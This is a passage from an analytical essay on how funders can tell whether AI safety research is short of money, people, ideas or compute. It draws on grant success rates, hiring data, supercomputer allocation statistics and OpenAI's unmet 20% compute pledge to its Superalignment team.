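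A chief of staff can also make it possible to hire other people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a good head of operations might enable an organisation to hire several more researchers. In the 2018 debate, one commenter had similarly argued that organisations would take almost anyone who could already run a research group or an operations team, but that such people were rare. The commenter thought juniors who needed close supervision would always outnumber the places for them, however talented they were.

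Something like the 2018 puzzle has reappeared in AI safety fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many tend to take fewer people than they have room for. Part of the difficulty is judging applicants. Organisations told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Some favoured four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

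In the earlier example, a search for a junior employee was worth nothing on average, which shows that the value of funding depends heavily on what the funder pays for.

| What changes | Expected value of a search |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 |
| Twice as many applicants, but half of recruits still work out | $0 |
| Better assessment, so that 70% of recruits work out | $100,000 |
| More managers, so that searching, training and supervision cost half as much | $150,000 |

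The organisation could call itself "talent-constrained" before any of these changes, and a funder might respond by paying for outreach to students, but that would only add applicants. Paying for work trials or an experienced manager would make the next search worthwhile. In all four cases, the leader would want between $450,000 and $525,000 to give up the junior employee already on staff, so the answer to the 2018 question would barely help the funder choose what to pay for.

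## What grant uptake and hiring reveal

In 2018 a leader could, without spending anything, tell 80,000 Hours that a junior hire was worth $450,000. Applying for a grant or filling a job takes time and money, so these actions should be better evidence of what people need. How much better depends on what people spend and give up to take them.

### What an application shows

A researcher who applies for a grant presumably expects to gain more than she spends on applying. If *p* is her chance of winning, *V* is what the award would be worth to her and *c* is the cost of applying, she applies when

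*p* × *V* > *c*.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research around the world. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and 60 awards, a success rate of about 7.5%. The awards total £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

Suppose an application takes 40 hours and a researcher's time is worth £75 an hour, so applying costs her £3,000. With a 7.5% chance of winning, she should apply if the award is worth more than £40,000 to her, which is less than a tenth of the average grant. Her application therefore shows only that she has some use for the money.

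The 2025 call for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was even easier to enter. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which they could send even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Suppose writing it takes $150 of someone's time, one applicant in five goes on to write a full proposal costing $3,000, and a quarter of those win. Each applicant then has a 5% chance of winning and an expected cost of $150 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $750, so applying is worthwhile for anyone who values a grant at more than $15,000. Grants in the call typically started at $50,000.

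A funder might open two such calls to 200 labs, one offering $50,000 for salaries and the other $50,000 in compute credits. The salaries would be worth $50,000 to each lab and the credits $20,000. Both are worth more than $15,000, so all 200 labs would apply to both calls, and the funder would see equal demand for compute and staff. If each lab could accept only one offer, all would take the salaries.

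Success rates are no better as a measure of scarcity. People stop applying when their chances get bad enough, so if the Alignment Project's awards were worth £40,000 to its least keen applicants, about 800 people would apply for 60 awards. If UK AISI doubled the number of awards, and there were enough similar researchers, about 1,600 would apply. The success rate would still be 7.5%, so the programme would look just as short of money.

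Uptake is stronger evidence of demand when people have to pay. Development economists had often assumed that poor households were short of credit, and randomised trials of microcredit (small loans, mostly to people whom banks don't serve) showed how many would borrow when a lender arrived. *Estimating the Impact of Microcredit on Those Who Take It Up* (Crépon, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) found that 13% of households took a loan in the Moroccan villages that got access, and none did in the comparison villages. In Hyderabad, India, a lender began working in 52 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, which raised the share of households with microcredit by only 8.4 percentage points (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015, *The Miracle of Microfinance?*).

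Many of the households that didn't borrow would presumably have accepted a gift. A tailor who could earn 15% a year from a second sewing machine is right to refuse a loan at 25%, but can still correctly say that the business is short of money. Others may have been able to borrow from relatives or may have feared debt. So low uptake suggests that few people wanted credit on the lender's terms, but it doesn't show that the rest had all the money they could use.

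The same goes for compute. A lab that would get $1,200 of value from 1,000 GPU-hours will apply for them if they are free and buy them for $1,000, but it won't pay the market price of $2,000. A funder that offers only free compute can't distinguish this lab from one that would get $10,000 of value from the same hours.

### Choosing between cash and compute

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with cloud computing and API credits. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helped fund the project, Amazon's cloud business was to provide up to £5 million of credits on top of the original £15 million. UK AISI announced the winners without saying how much of each resource applicants had requested. Even if it had, a request for credits wouldn't show that applicants preferred them to cash, because they could ask for both.

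Fellowships don't let people choose between kinds of support. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic employees mentor researchers for four months. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total stipend at a little over $65,000, and says fellows also get about $15,000 a month for compute and other research expenses, or about $60,000 in total. MATS, the fellowship run by MATS Research, offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of compute, and free housing and food. Applicants to either programme may mostly want the stipend, the compute, the mentor or a job afterwards.

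Open Philanthropy required applicants to say what kind of funding they wanted, such as salaries or research expenses (including compute). But it also said it expected to decide faster on some grants for research expenses, which gave applicants in a hurry a reason to ask for compute.

Applicants may also ask for little because their plans are small. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 of compute for one experiment. Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, encouraged him to think bigger. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal got $1 million to start something ambitious in software verification, and they eventually founded a company. They later said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

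A tally of first requests would have listed Gross as needing compute. The experiment did need it, but a hundred times as much money went to a plan that didn't exist when Gross applied. Mendel chose a success story, and other applicants may have needed only the $10,000 they asked for. Still, if grantmakers often change what people apply for, applicants' first requests are weak evidence of what limits their work.

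A choice between equal offers gives better evidence, but funders have to design it carefully. If a lab can take $50,000 in cash or $50,000 in compute credits, it should take the cash even if it badly needs compute, because cash can buy compute. Funders learn more if the credits are worth more than the cash. A lab that turns down $60,000 in credits for $50,000 in cash probably didn't want another $60,000 of compute.

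Restricting both offers doesn't always help, because a lab can move money within its own budget. The earlier lab spends $900,000 on staff and $100,000 on compute. If it wins $50,000 of compute credits, it can have $150,000 of compute without changing how it spends its own money. If it wins $50,000 for salaries instead, it can move $50,000 of its own money from salaries to compute and end up with the same totals for each. It has no reason to prefer either grant, so its choice doesn't show whether it needs staff or compute more.

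A new lab with no compute budget can't do this. If it chooses the credits, it has to use them for compute and pay for staff some other way. Funders can therefore learn most from labs that currently spend less on the offered input than the offer is worth, or whose other grants have strict conditions.

### Why so many applicants get nothing

Four recent programmes accepted similar shares of their applicants.

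| Programme | Applications | Awards or offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | about 7.5% |
| UK AISI's systemic safety grants | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5.5% |

UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes grants for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks. Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants, which supports projects in many fields, through the blog Astral Codex Ten.

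The similar percentages could easily have different causes. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives several reasons why a single programme didn't fund applications. Some ideas were good but needed more evaluation than Alexander could give them, some raised conflicts of interest, some didn't fit, and some were left out because there wasn't enough money. A funder that saw only the figure of 42 out of 654 might try to fix any one of these problems.

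Money seems to have been at least one of the limits on the Alignment Project. UK AISI started with a little over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million by the time it announced the awards. At £450,000 each, £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. Unless UK AISI lowered its standards when the new money arrived, it had more good proposals than it could originally afford.

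We can't tell from that whether another £20 million could have been spent well. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and turned down 41 of them. Funding those 41 would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size. If the best of them scored almost as well as the weakest winners, the programme was still short of money. If they scored much lower, that would suggest it was short of good proposals. UK AISI first said it would open another round in summer 2026, but later called a similar programme unlikely that year, so we won't soon get the evidence from new applications.

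MATS is short of places with mentors. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 (*Summer 2026*), so a larger stipend budget alone wouldn't have created many more places. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026) reports that 108 people accepted offers, about 90% of the roughly 120 who got them. The acceptance rate is more informative than the number of applications (2,200), because accepting means giving up a summer. It shows that most successful applicants had no better option, but not which part of the package they wanted.

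Reviewers can also mistake good proposals for weak ones. A commenter on Mendel's post, who had talked to Coefficient Giving three times, thought most of its grantmakers didn't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to recognise useful work on them. Mendel partly agrees, citing a lack of expertise "to tell good proposals from bad" as one likely reason Coefficient Giving neglects some areas. In those areas, a high rejection rate might reflect a shortage of suitable reviewers.

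### Money left unspent

lukeprog's warning that millions of dollars could sit in an account for want of a grantmaker is one explanation for unspent money. The supporting figures come mostly from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a job advert, says the team had three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. Mendel reports that the team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million, with about the same distribution of impact per dollar.

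If the extra grants were as good as the earlier ones, the team was probably short of reviewers before it grew. But the team itself judged the quality of the grants, before most of the new ones could have produced much. The number of good proposals might also have tripled, in which case the team needed more staff, but hiring explains only part of the increase in grants.

Coefficient Giving has since found ways to spend more per grantmaker. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. It increased its spending partly by shortening investigations, requiring fewer approvals and making much larger grants, including $160 million to a new alignment organisation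 called Resolution.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, gave away much less over its whole life. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Coefficient Giving would have had to approve roughly 3,700 grants of that size to spend what it gave Resolution. A funder short of reviewers can therefore spend all its money by favouring large organisations, so a falling balance doesn't show that small projects are getting the attention they need.

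Other funders review less. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose figures are partly guesses, lists 70 staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and 226 grants in 2025. Manifund, an open funding platform, made 234 grants with one staff member. Its grants averaged only about $26,000, and independent grantmakers outside its staff make many of the decisions. Still, the comparison suggests that a funder's shortage of reviewers depends a lot on how carefully it wants to check each grant.

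The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026 with about $3.7 million unspent, roughly a year's grants at its average rate. It still had applications to fund, and planned to give about three-quarters of the money to those and similar projects and the rest to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The departing head, Caleb Parikh, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had other valuable things to do, and that some of the most exciting grants were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

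Parikh also doubted that "evaluator hours" were the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thought the field needed to get better at noticing important things others had missed. The successor fund thinks organisations and founders are scarce. These views don't necessarily contradict each other, because making a $43,000 grant to an individual requires very different things of a funder than making a $160 million grant to a new institute.

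### Telling a shortage of ideas from a shortage of people

Coefficient Giving says it has more promising proposals than it can investigate. But it also says, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, that it and other funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Both can be true if proposals are plentiful on popular subjects and missing on others. Applications could be missing because nobody has thought of the project, or because nobody able to run it is free.

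Several observations could help a funder tell these apart.

| What the funder looks at | If ideas are scarce | If people are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected proposals | Capable teams with weak questions | Good questions from teams that couldn't answer them |
| A public list of projects with funding attached | Capable teams claim most of them | Most stay unclaimed |
| New recruits' first months | They look for a project | They take over one that was waiting |
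| Proposals from strong teams | Many teams propose nearly the same thing | Few teams apply, with varied proposals |

UK AISI should already have some of the evidence for the first row. It assessed every application for innovation and team capability, among other things. If it published rejected applications' average scores on those two criteria, we could see which was usually lower. Reviewers may think an idea is better when a famous researcher proposes it, so it would help if some of them scored the ideas without seeing the applicants' names.

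The founder appeal is close to the test in the second row. Coefficient Giving wanted, among other things, policy work in neglected countries and better specifications for how AI models should behave. lukeprog mentions dozens of projects that its staff think somebody should start. With ideas and money available, founders seem to be the missing input. In May 2026 lukeprog said that Coefficient Giving had closed a call for proposals partly to free staff to look for founders. Closing a call also reduces the number of applications, regardless of what researchers need.

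Mendel's experience suggests that ordinary research projects are limited more by ideas. Mendel spends most of the job seeking better proposals, for example by pitching research agendas to promising researchers. A colleague credits Mendel with funding dozens of projects by capable people, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. If a conversation about what to study was enough to bring them in, they were available and lacked a research direction, but if they came because Mendel had money, they lacked a grant. A funder could test this by offering some researchers only the pitch and others only the extra money.

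Unclaimed projects are also ambiguous. Capable people may have read the list and thought the ideas were bad, and the funder would mistake this for a shortage of founders. The funder should ask some of the people who declined why they did, and offer them the same money for a project of their own. If they accept and propose something better, the funder was short of good ideas. If they still refuse because they like their present jobs, it was short of available people.

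A senior researcher who can see which questions matter can often also supervise juniors working on them, so losing that person leaves a lab with fewer ideas and less capacity to test them. A funder that counted these as separate shortages would pay to fix each one, even though a single hire could address both.

### Vacancies and wages

Employers also spend some time or money when they advertise a job, though often not much. Before 2021, surveys repeatedly found that companies saw hiring AI talent as their biggest barrier to adopting AI, but in 2021 CSET found little evidence of a large and urgent talent gap. The supply of software developers and data scientists was growing to meet demand, and CSET saw no gap for less technical jobs such as project management. Any shortage was probably limited to a few highly specialised roles, such as research scientists.

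CSET studied the whole American AI workforce before ChatGPT, so its finding is weak evidence about alignment hiring today. The exception is still relevant because many alignment jobs are research jobs. David Autor, an economist at MIT, explained that most AI tools don't take many years to learn, whereas surgeons and nuclear engineers need five to ten years of training. Engineers may likewise learn to run alignment experiments fairly quickly, but learning to supervise a research programme may take many years.

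A count of vacancies can't distinguish a growing organisation from one that can't find anyone. If hiring is steady, then

open vacancies = hires per month × months to fill each post.

The number of vacancies alone doesn't show how hard an organisation finds it to hire. An organisation that hires one person a month and takes four months to fill each post will have four vacancies at any time. One that hires someone every six months and takes two years to fill each post will also have four, though only the second has much trouble hiring.

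An employer's own timetable may also slow hiring. Coefficient Giving closed applications for its technical safety jobs on 24 November 2025 and hoped to make offers in February, after a paid work test and interviews. Even if a perfect candidate had applied on the first day, these posts would have stayed open for about three months.

The number of people an employer is willing to hire is better evidence. When Mendel got an offer in about 2024, the team was no longer considering anyone else. A year later, it wanted three or four more grantmakers and wasn't sure it would find enough who met its standards. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving was trying to fill ten or more jobs across its work on AI and other catastrophic risks. lukeprog said the organization routinely hired fewer people than planned and had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

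Scott Alexander was less surprised by the shortage after reading that grantmakers needed about six years of relevant experience, and complained that appeals about the shortage led thousands of smart people to apply for jobs they couldn't get. lukeprog replied that several successful recruits had come straight from university, but that the number of experienced managers limited how many such recruits Coefficient Giving could take. Another commenter pointed out that those recruits had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. So the vacancies show a shortage, but one that depends on Coefficient Giving's standards and its supply of managers.

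If employers can't find enough people, we would expect them to offer more money. There are signs of this in AI safety. METR's salaries go up to $503,000, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". AI companies compete even for people at the start of their careers. An Anthropic fellow's $3,850 a week comes to about $200,000 a year, more than the $126,000 to $171,000 that Coefficient Giving advertised for its most junior grantmaking post in 2025. In past cohorts, a quarter to a half of the fellows also got full-time job offers from Anthropic.

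High pay is only weak evidence of a shortage specific to safety research, because AI companies want many of the same skills for other work. METR might have to pay $503,000 for an engineer even if plenty of engineers wanted to work on safety, because they could earn as much building products. To find out whether higher pay brings more people into the field, a funder would need to know where new recruits worked before and what they were paid there.

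Even in a real shortage, an employer may not raise pay to attract applicants if existing staff would have to get the same rise. lukeprog expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. If delaying those grants by a year loses a tenth of their value, four extra grantmakers would be worth $12 million. Doubling the pay of all 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving would cost $14 million a year, assuming they earn an average of $200,000.

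Mendel says most people who could do the job would rather stay in research, so money may not be what keeps them away either. The commenter who criticised Coefficient Giving's technical understanding had sent it a list of about ten possible grantmakers, and reported that many didn't want to give up their present work but would be interested in making grants part-time. The Long-Term Future Fund had relied largely on people like that, and when it closed, some of its managers planned to continue making grants part-time elsewhere. Unfilled full-time posts therefore don't show how many people are available to make grants part-time.

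## What the use of allocated compute reveals

Compute grants leave more evidence than most grants because centres that share computers among researchers record how much time each group requested, received and used. If a lab says it is short of compute and then leaves half its award unused, a funder can't conclude from that alone that the lab was wrong. The lab may have had nobody to write the code, or the hours may have arrived after the deadline.

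### From a request to a busy chip

A group that wants time on a shared machine requests a number of GPU-hours, and the centre awards some or all of them. The group then submits jobs, which a program called a scheduler assigns to particular chips. The chips do the calculations, though they may also sit waiting for data. We can follow the hours through these steps with three ratios:

award ratio = hours awarded ÷ hours requested

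allocation utilisation = hours assigned to the group's jobs ÷ hours awarded

busy share = hours the chips spend calculating ÷ hours assigned to jobs

Suppose a lab requests 100,000 GPU-hours for a year of experiments.

| Step | GPU-hours | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 100,000 | – |
| Awarded | 30,000 | 30% |
| Assigned to jobs | 27,000 | 90% |
| Chips calculating | 10,800 | 40% |

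The lab got less than a third of the compute it wanted, yet its chips sat idle for 16,200 of the hours it took. Someone who saw only the award would think the lab was short of compute, while someone who looked inside the jobs would think it was wasteful.

Suppose the chips were waiting for data from slow storage, and an engineer could fix this in two weeks and raise the busy share to 80%. The lab would gain 10,800 hours of calculation. Without the fix, it would need another 27,000 GPU-hours to gain as much. At the prices in the first example, $4,000 for a week of someone's time and $2 for a GPU-hour, the engineer would cost $8,000 and the extra compute $54,000. The lab's director could truthfully say that more compute would help, but the lab would do better to ask for the engineer.

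### Requests that exceed supply

National supercomputing centres often get requests for far more time than they can offer. In one quarterly round, HPCwire reported, American researchers requested 917 million hours from XSEDE, the programme that then allocated time on academic supercomputers. XSEDE awarded 150 projects a total of 324 million hours, 35% of the amount requested. XSEDE valued these hours at about five cents each, so they are not comparable with GPU-hours at $2. In Australia's 2026 round, 245 applications asked for more than 2.2 billion hours, nearly three times the supply, according to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

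XSEDE refused 593 million requested hours, partly because of its reviewers' judgements and partly because it had too little machine time. The total doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't measure the shortage.

Results from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) are more useful, because the country's compute supply roughly tripled in a year. The table gives CPUs in core-years (one core for one year) and GPUs in a yearly unit that adjusts for chip model.

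| | CPUs, 2024 | CPUs, 2025 | GPUs, 2024 | GPUs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 232,560 | 700,192 | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 444,810 | 491,353 | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Awarded | 189,102 | 416,260 | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Award ratio | 43% | 84% | 21% | 31% |

In 2025 the Alliance had more CPU time than researchers requested, but it awarded only 84% of what they requested. It scales requests according to their size and the application's score, and it gives nothing to applications that score below 2.1 out of 5. So an award ratio well below 100% can occur without a shortage.

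GPUs were scarce, with requests at more than twice capacity, so the award ratio would have been only 44% even if the Alliance had awarded every GPU. The Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity through the competition. It had to match requests to the types of chip on each machine, and researchers without an award can use spare time when it is available.

CPU requests rose by only 10% when CPU capacity tripled, while GPU requests rose by 83%. The Alliance says that demand for GPUs for AI has grown considerably, which could explain much of the difference, but some applicants may also have asked for more because more was available. The Alliance awarded 2.7 times as much GPU time as the year before, yet the award ratio rose by only ten percentage points. A funder who used that ratio to judge whether new compute had relieved a shortage would see only a modest improvement, even though many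 researchers had far more to work with.

The Alliance also says that applicants find their GPU needs hard to estimate, and that they usually request too much and then use too little. It doesn't say by how much. If the average request was twice the real need, researchers needed about 21,900 units, 60% more than they got. The 2025 awards would have covered the real need only if requests were at least 3.2 times that need. Canada could therefore be short of GPUs even if most requests are overstated.

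A lab that expects the funder to cut its request can rationally ask for too much, as in the earlier example of a lab that wants 10,000 GPU-hours more than the foundation would give. The Alliance's rules may add another small reason, because a group must request at least 25 units of GPU time to enter the competition, and winning an award gives its jobs higher priority. A group that needs 20 units therefore has some reason to ask for 25.

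### What happens to the hours after the award

*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) examined 13,226 allocations that XSEDE made between July 2011 and December 2016. Researchers used about 89% of the allocated hours but never used 4,688 of the allocations (35%).

Both figures can be true because a few large allocations contained most of the hours. Holders of the largest 1% of allocations used 97% of their time and left no allocation untouched, while holders of the smallest quarter used 39% of theirs and left more than half of those allocations untouched. An untouched allocation doesn't always mean an abandoned project, because Simakov and colleagues counted a project with access to three machines as three allocations. A team could do all its work on one machine and leave the other two allocations untouched.

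More than half of the untouched allocations belonged to "Campus Champions", university staff who help local researchers get started on national machines. These allocations were open-ended, and their holders used only 9% of the hours. Excluding these allocations, the untouched share falls to about a fifth. A foundation that gave small amounts of compute to many beginners should probably expect something similar, and might accept that if a few of them did good work.

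Simakov and colleagues also report that the 27% of projects that ran at least one job on more than 1,023 cores accounted for 73% of use. They ranked projects by the size of their largest job, not by total hours, so the 27% of projects that used the most hours must have accounted for at least 73%.

More recent figures, from *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024), rank people by their total use of ACCESS, the programme that replaced XSEDE, from September 2022 to December 2023. About 10% of users consumed about 90% of the compute. Among principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, the top tenth accounted for slightly under 80%, so the average investigator in that group used about 35 times as much as the average investigator outside it. Because use is this concentrated, a count of hours will mostly reflect the habits of a few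 large groups, and a survey that gives every researcher one vote will mostly record the views of people who use little compute.

In the round that HPCwire described, researchers requested nearly three times what they received, but the queues on XSEDE's machines suggested a much smaller shortage. Simakov and colleagues estimated that if the machines had been 10% to 20% larger, 95% of the jobs waiting in the queue could have started at once. But the queue contained only jobs from people who already had an allocation, and Simakov and colleagues assumed that allocations would stay the same size. Their estimate therefore leaves out whatever researchers would have run if XSEDE had granted more of their requests. A funder deciding whose requests to reject would need more than this estimate of how to shorten waiting times.

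### Assigned chips and busy chips

A computing centre can measure its use as a share of the GPU-hours that were available or of all the GPU-hours installed. The University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a page of statistics for one of the university's clusters, gives both figures. In the year to date, jobs used 77.7% of available GPU-hours and 73.5% of installed GPU-hours. The second figure is lower because the hardware was up 94.6% of the time.

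Both figures count a chip as in use once the scheduler has assigned it to a job. The university warns that the scheduler doesn't record whether the chip was doing anything, and that it hasn't yet installed software to measure this. If assigned chips were busy half the time, about 37% of the installed GPU-hours would have gone into calculations. The scheduler's records also omit which model of GPU each job used, so the university can't tell whether researchers are competing for the newest chips while older ones sit idle.

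Jobs vary in how fully they use their processors. Simakov and colleagues report that most jobs running on several processors used all or nearly all of their cores. But early data from Stampede2, then a new machine with many cores in each node, suggested that a significant share of jobs might not be making the best use of it. Researchers may need time, or an engineer's help, to adapt old programs to new hardware, so a centre's busy share could be low for a while after it buys better chips.

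A cluster with spare hours can still have a harmful queue. A researcher who needs eight chips at once can't start if only five are free, and idle chips at 4 a.m. on Sunday don't help someone who needed them on Thursday. In the simplest model of a queue, with one machine and jobs of varying length arriving at random,

average wait = average job length × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time the machine is in use. At 50% the average job waits for as long as it takes to run. At 78% it waits about 3.5 times as long, and at 95% 19 times as long. A cluster with hundreds of chips has much shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as it fills up. A funder who demanded 95% utilisation would therefore save money on chips and spend some of it on researchers who are waiting for results.

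Clusters can fill these gaps with work that can stop when something more urgent arrives, as the Chicago cluster does. This makes good use of the chips but makes utilisation a poorer guide to need, because researchers will find something to run on free chips, and whether it was worth running can't be judged from a log.

### Padding and honest error

If labs request more compute than they use, they may be padding their requests or forecasting badly. An experiment on a much smaller forecast helps to distinguish between these explanations.

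Users usually give the scheduler an estimate of how long each job will run, so that it can fit short jobs into gaps between long ones. Schedulers also usually stop any job that exceeds its estimate, so users have good reason to add a margin to avoid losing a nearly finished calculation. Many computer scientists assumed that this was why the estimates were so inaccurate.

Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004), in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, tested the assumption by asking users for estimates with no threat of stopping the job, and by offering a reward for accuracy. About half the users gave a better estimate, but average accuracy did not improve substantially. *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*, a dissertation that describes what seems to be the same experiment, gives an average inaccuracy of 61% under the usual rules and 57% under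 the new ones.

The error fell by only four of its 61 percentage points, or about 7%. It should have fallen much more if deliberate padding had caused most of it. The remaining error was probably honest, although habit may have played a part, since someone who enters the same number for every job might keep doing so after the rules change.

Other evidence suggests that users only roughly guess how long their jobs will run. *Modeling user runtime estimates* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2006) found that about 90% of jobs in the records it studied had one of only 20 estimates. Real running times vary much more.

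These users were making a fairly easy forecast. A job is one program that runs for hours or days, and the user may have run something like it the week before. A lab that applies for a year of compute has to predict which experiments will fail, how often it will repeat the others and whether the person due to run them will still work there. An incentive-compatible procedure would discourage the lab from exaggerating, but it can't give the lab knowledge it doesn't have. Judging by this experiment, most of the error in the lab's estimate might remain.

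A trial would probably do more than a reward to help labs estimate how much compute they need. The Canadian Alliance advises people to start using GPUs before they apply for an award, and to ask its staff for help measuring what their programs need. Computer scientists have found that predictions based on a user's past jobs can be considerably more accurate than the user's own. A funder could similarly start from a lab's usage last year and ask only what will be different this year. This works badly for labs about to begin a new kind of research, which are often the labs a funder most wants to hear from.

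### Rules that take back unused hours

Some centres try to discourage excessive requests by reclaiming hours that projects are slow to use. ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out new rules for one of the US Department of Energy's computing programmes. (ASCR is the department's office for advanced scientific computing.)

| Date of the cut | Share of award used | Share of unused hours removed |
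|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10–25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25–50% | 25% |

Suppose a project is awarded a million hours and avoids the November cut, but has used only 240,000 by late February. In March it will lose half of the remaining 760,000 hours and keep 380,000. If it first runs another 11,000 hours of any calculation, even a pointless one, it will have used just over 25% of its award. It will then lose only a quarter of the remaining 749,000 hours and keep about 562,000, which is about 182,000 more than it would have kept otherwise. ASCR emails each project its current usage two weeks before the cut, which helps honest projects that have lost track but also helps projects that want to inflate their usage.

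The March cut may also hurt the wrong projects. Two projects might each have used 240,000 hours of a million-hour award. One needs the full million but started late. The other padded its request and needs only 160,000 more. The cut leaves each with 380,000 hours to use. The late starter is now 380,000 hours short, while the padded project still has more than twice what it needs. If the second project had requested only the 400,000 hours it needed, it would have used 60% of its award and lost nothing, but it would have had no margin for mistakes.

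The rules free up hours that other people can use, and ASCR considers written requests for exemptions case by case, so a group that starts late for a good reason may be exempted. To discourage padding, though, a centre also has to consider a group's past use when making its next award, as the Canadian Alliance does with GPU utilisation. This also gives a group with spare hours at the end of the year a reason to use them up.

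The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) accounts for timing by comparing each project's use with its own plan. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* gives the example of two projects that each have 100,000 units for the year and use 9,000 in the first quarter. One had planned to use 25,000 units every quarter. It used 36% of what it planned, so NLR removes 55% of the planned amount, or 13,750 units. The other had planned to use 10,000 units that quarter while it developed its programs. It used 90% of that, so it loses nothing.

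By the start of the last quarter, the first project has 32,250 units left and the second has 46,000. They have done the same amount of computing, so the difference comes entirely from their plans. Relying on plans seems fairer to slow starters than a fixed threshold, at least if they can foresee the slow start. It also rewards applicants for planning to use most of their hours late in the year, when everyone else may be trying to do the same.

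Once a centre adopts rules like these, its usage figures partly measure how much researchers want to avoid losing hours. A funder comparing two centres would need to know the rules at each before treating higher utilisation as evidence of greater need.

### Shared computers for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, offers safety researchers free time on a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs. If all of them ran constantly, they would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. Where CAIS names researchers and papers that the cluster has supported, it gives no figures for hours requested, awarded or used. The papers show that people did useful work on the cluster, but not whether they had enough GPUs.

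CAIS also provides a team to support users, on the grounds that large models are cumbersome as well as expensive to run. If that team makes jobs run better, a researcher may get more from an hour of CAIS compute than from an hour bought with ordinary cloud credit. A funder who saw good results could then wrongly attribute them entirely to the hardware.

CAIS accepts new outside applications for compute only from researchers who already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The number of applications would therefore be a poor measure of how many safety researchers want compute, because those without such a grant can't apply.

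The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the shared American facility that prompted CSET's survey, supports research well beyond AI safety. *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report from the US National Science Foundation, says the pilot has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. Some projects bear on safety, including one that studies the internal workings of large language models and another that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Others use AI to identify farm pests or plan cancer treatment. The report doesn't say how many hours teams requested or used, or how many teams work on safety.

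A count of teams can't replace those hours. XSEDE could have reported 13,226 allocations as a sign of its reach, even though researchers never used a third of them. Programmes that give compute to alignment researchers, including UK AISI with its Amazon credits, could help other funders by publishing the total hours requested, awarded and assigned to jobs. They could help more by also publishing how many requests they refused because of low quality and how many because the compute had run out.

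### The Superalignment team's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Within a year, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budgets. According to these people, managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests, although its total use was far below the promised share. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

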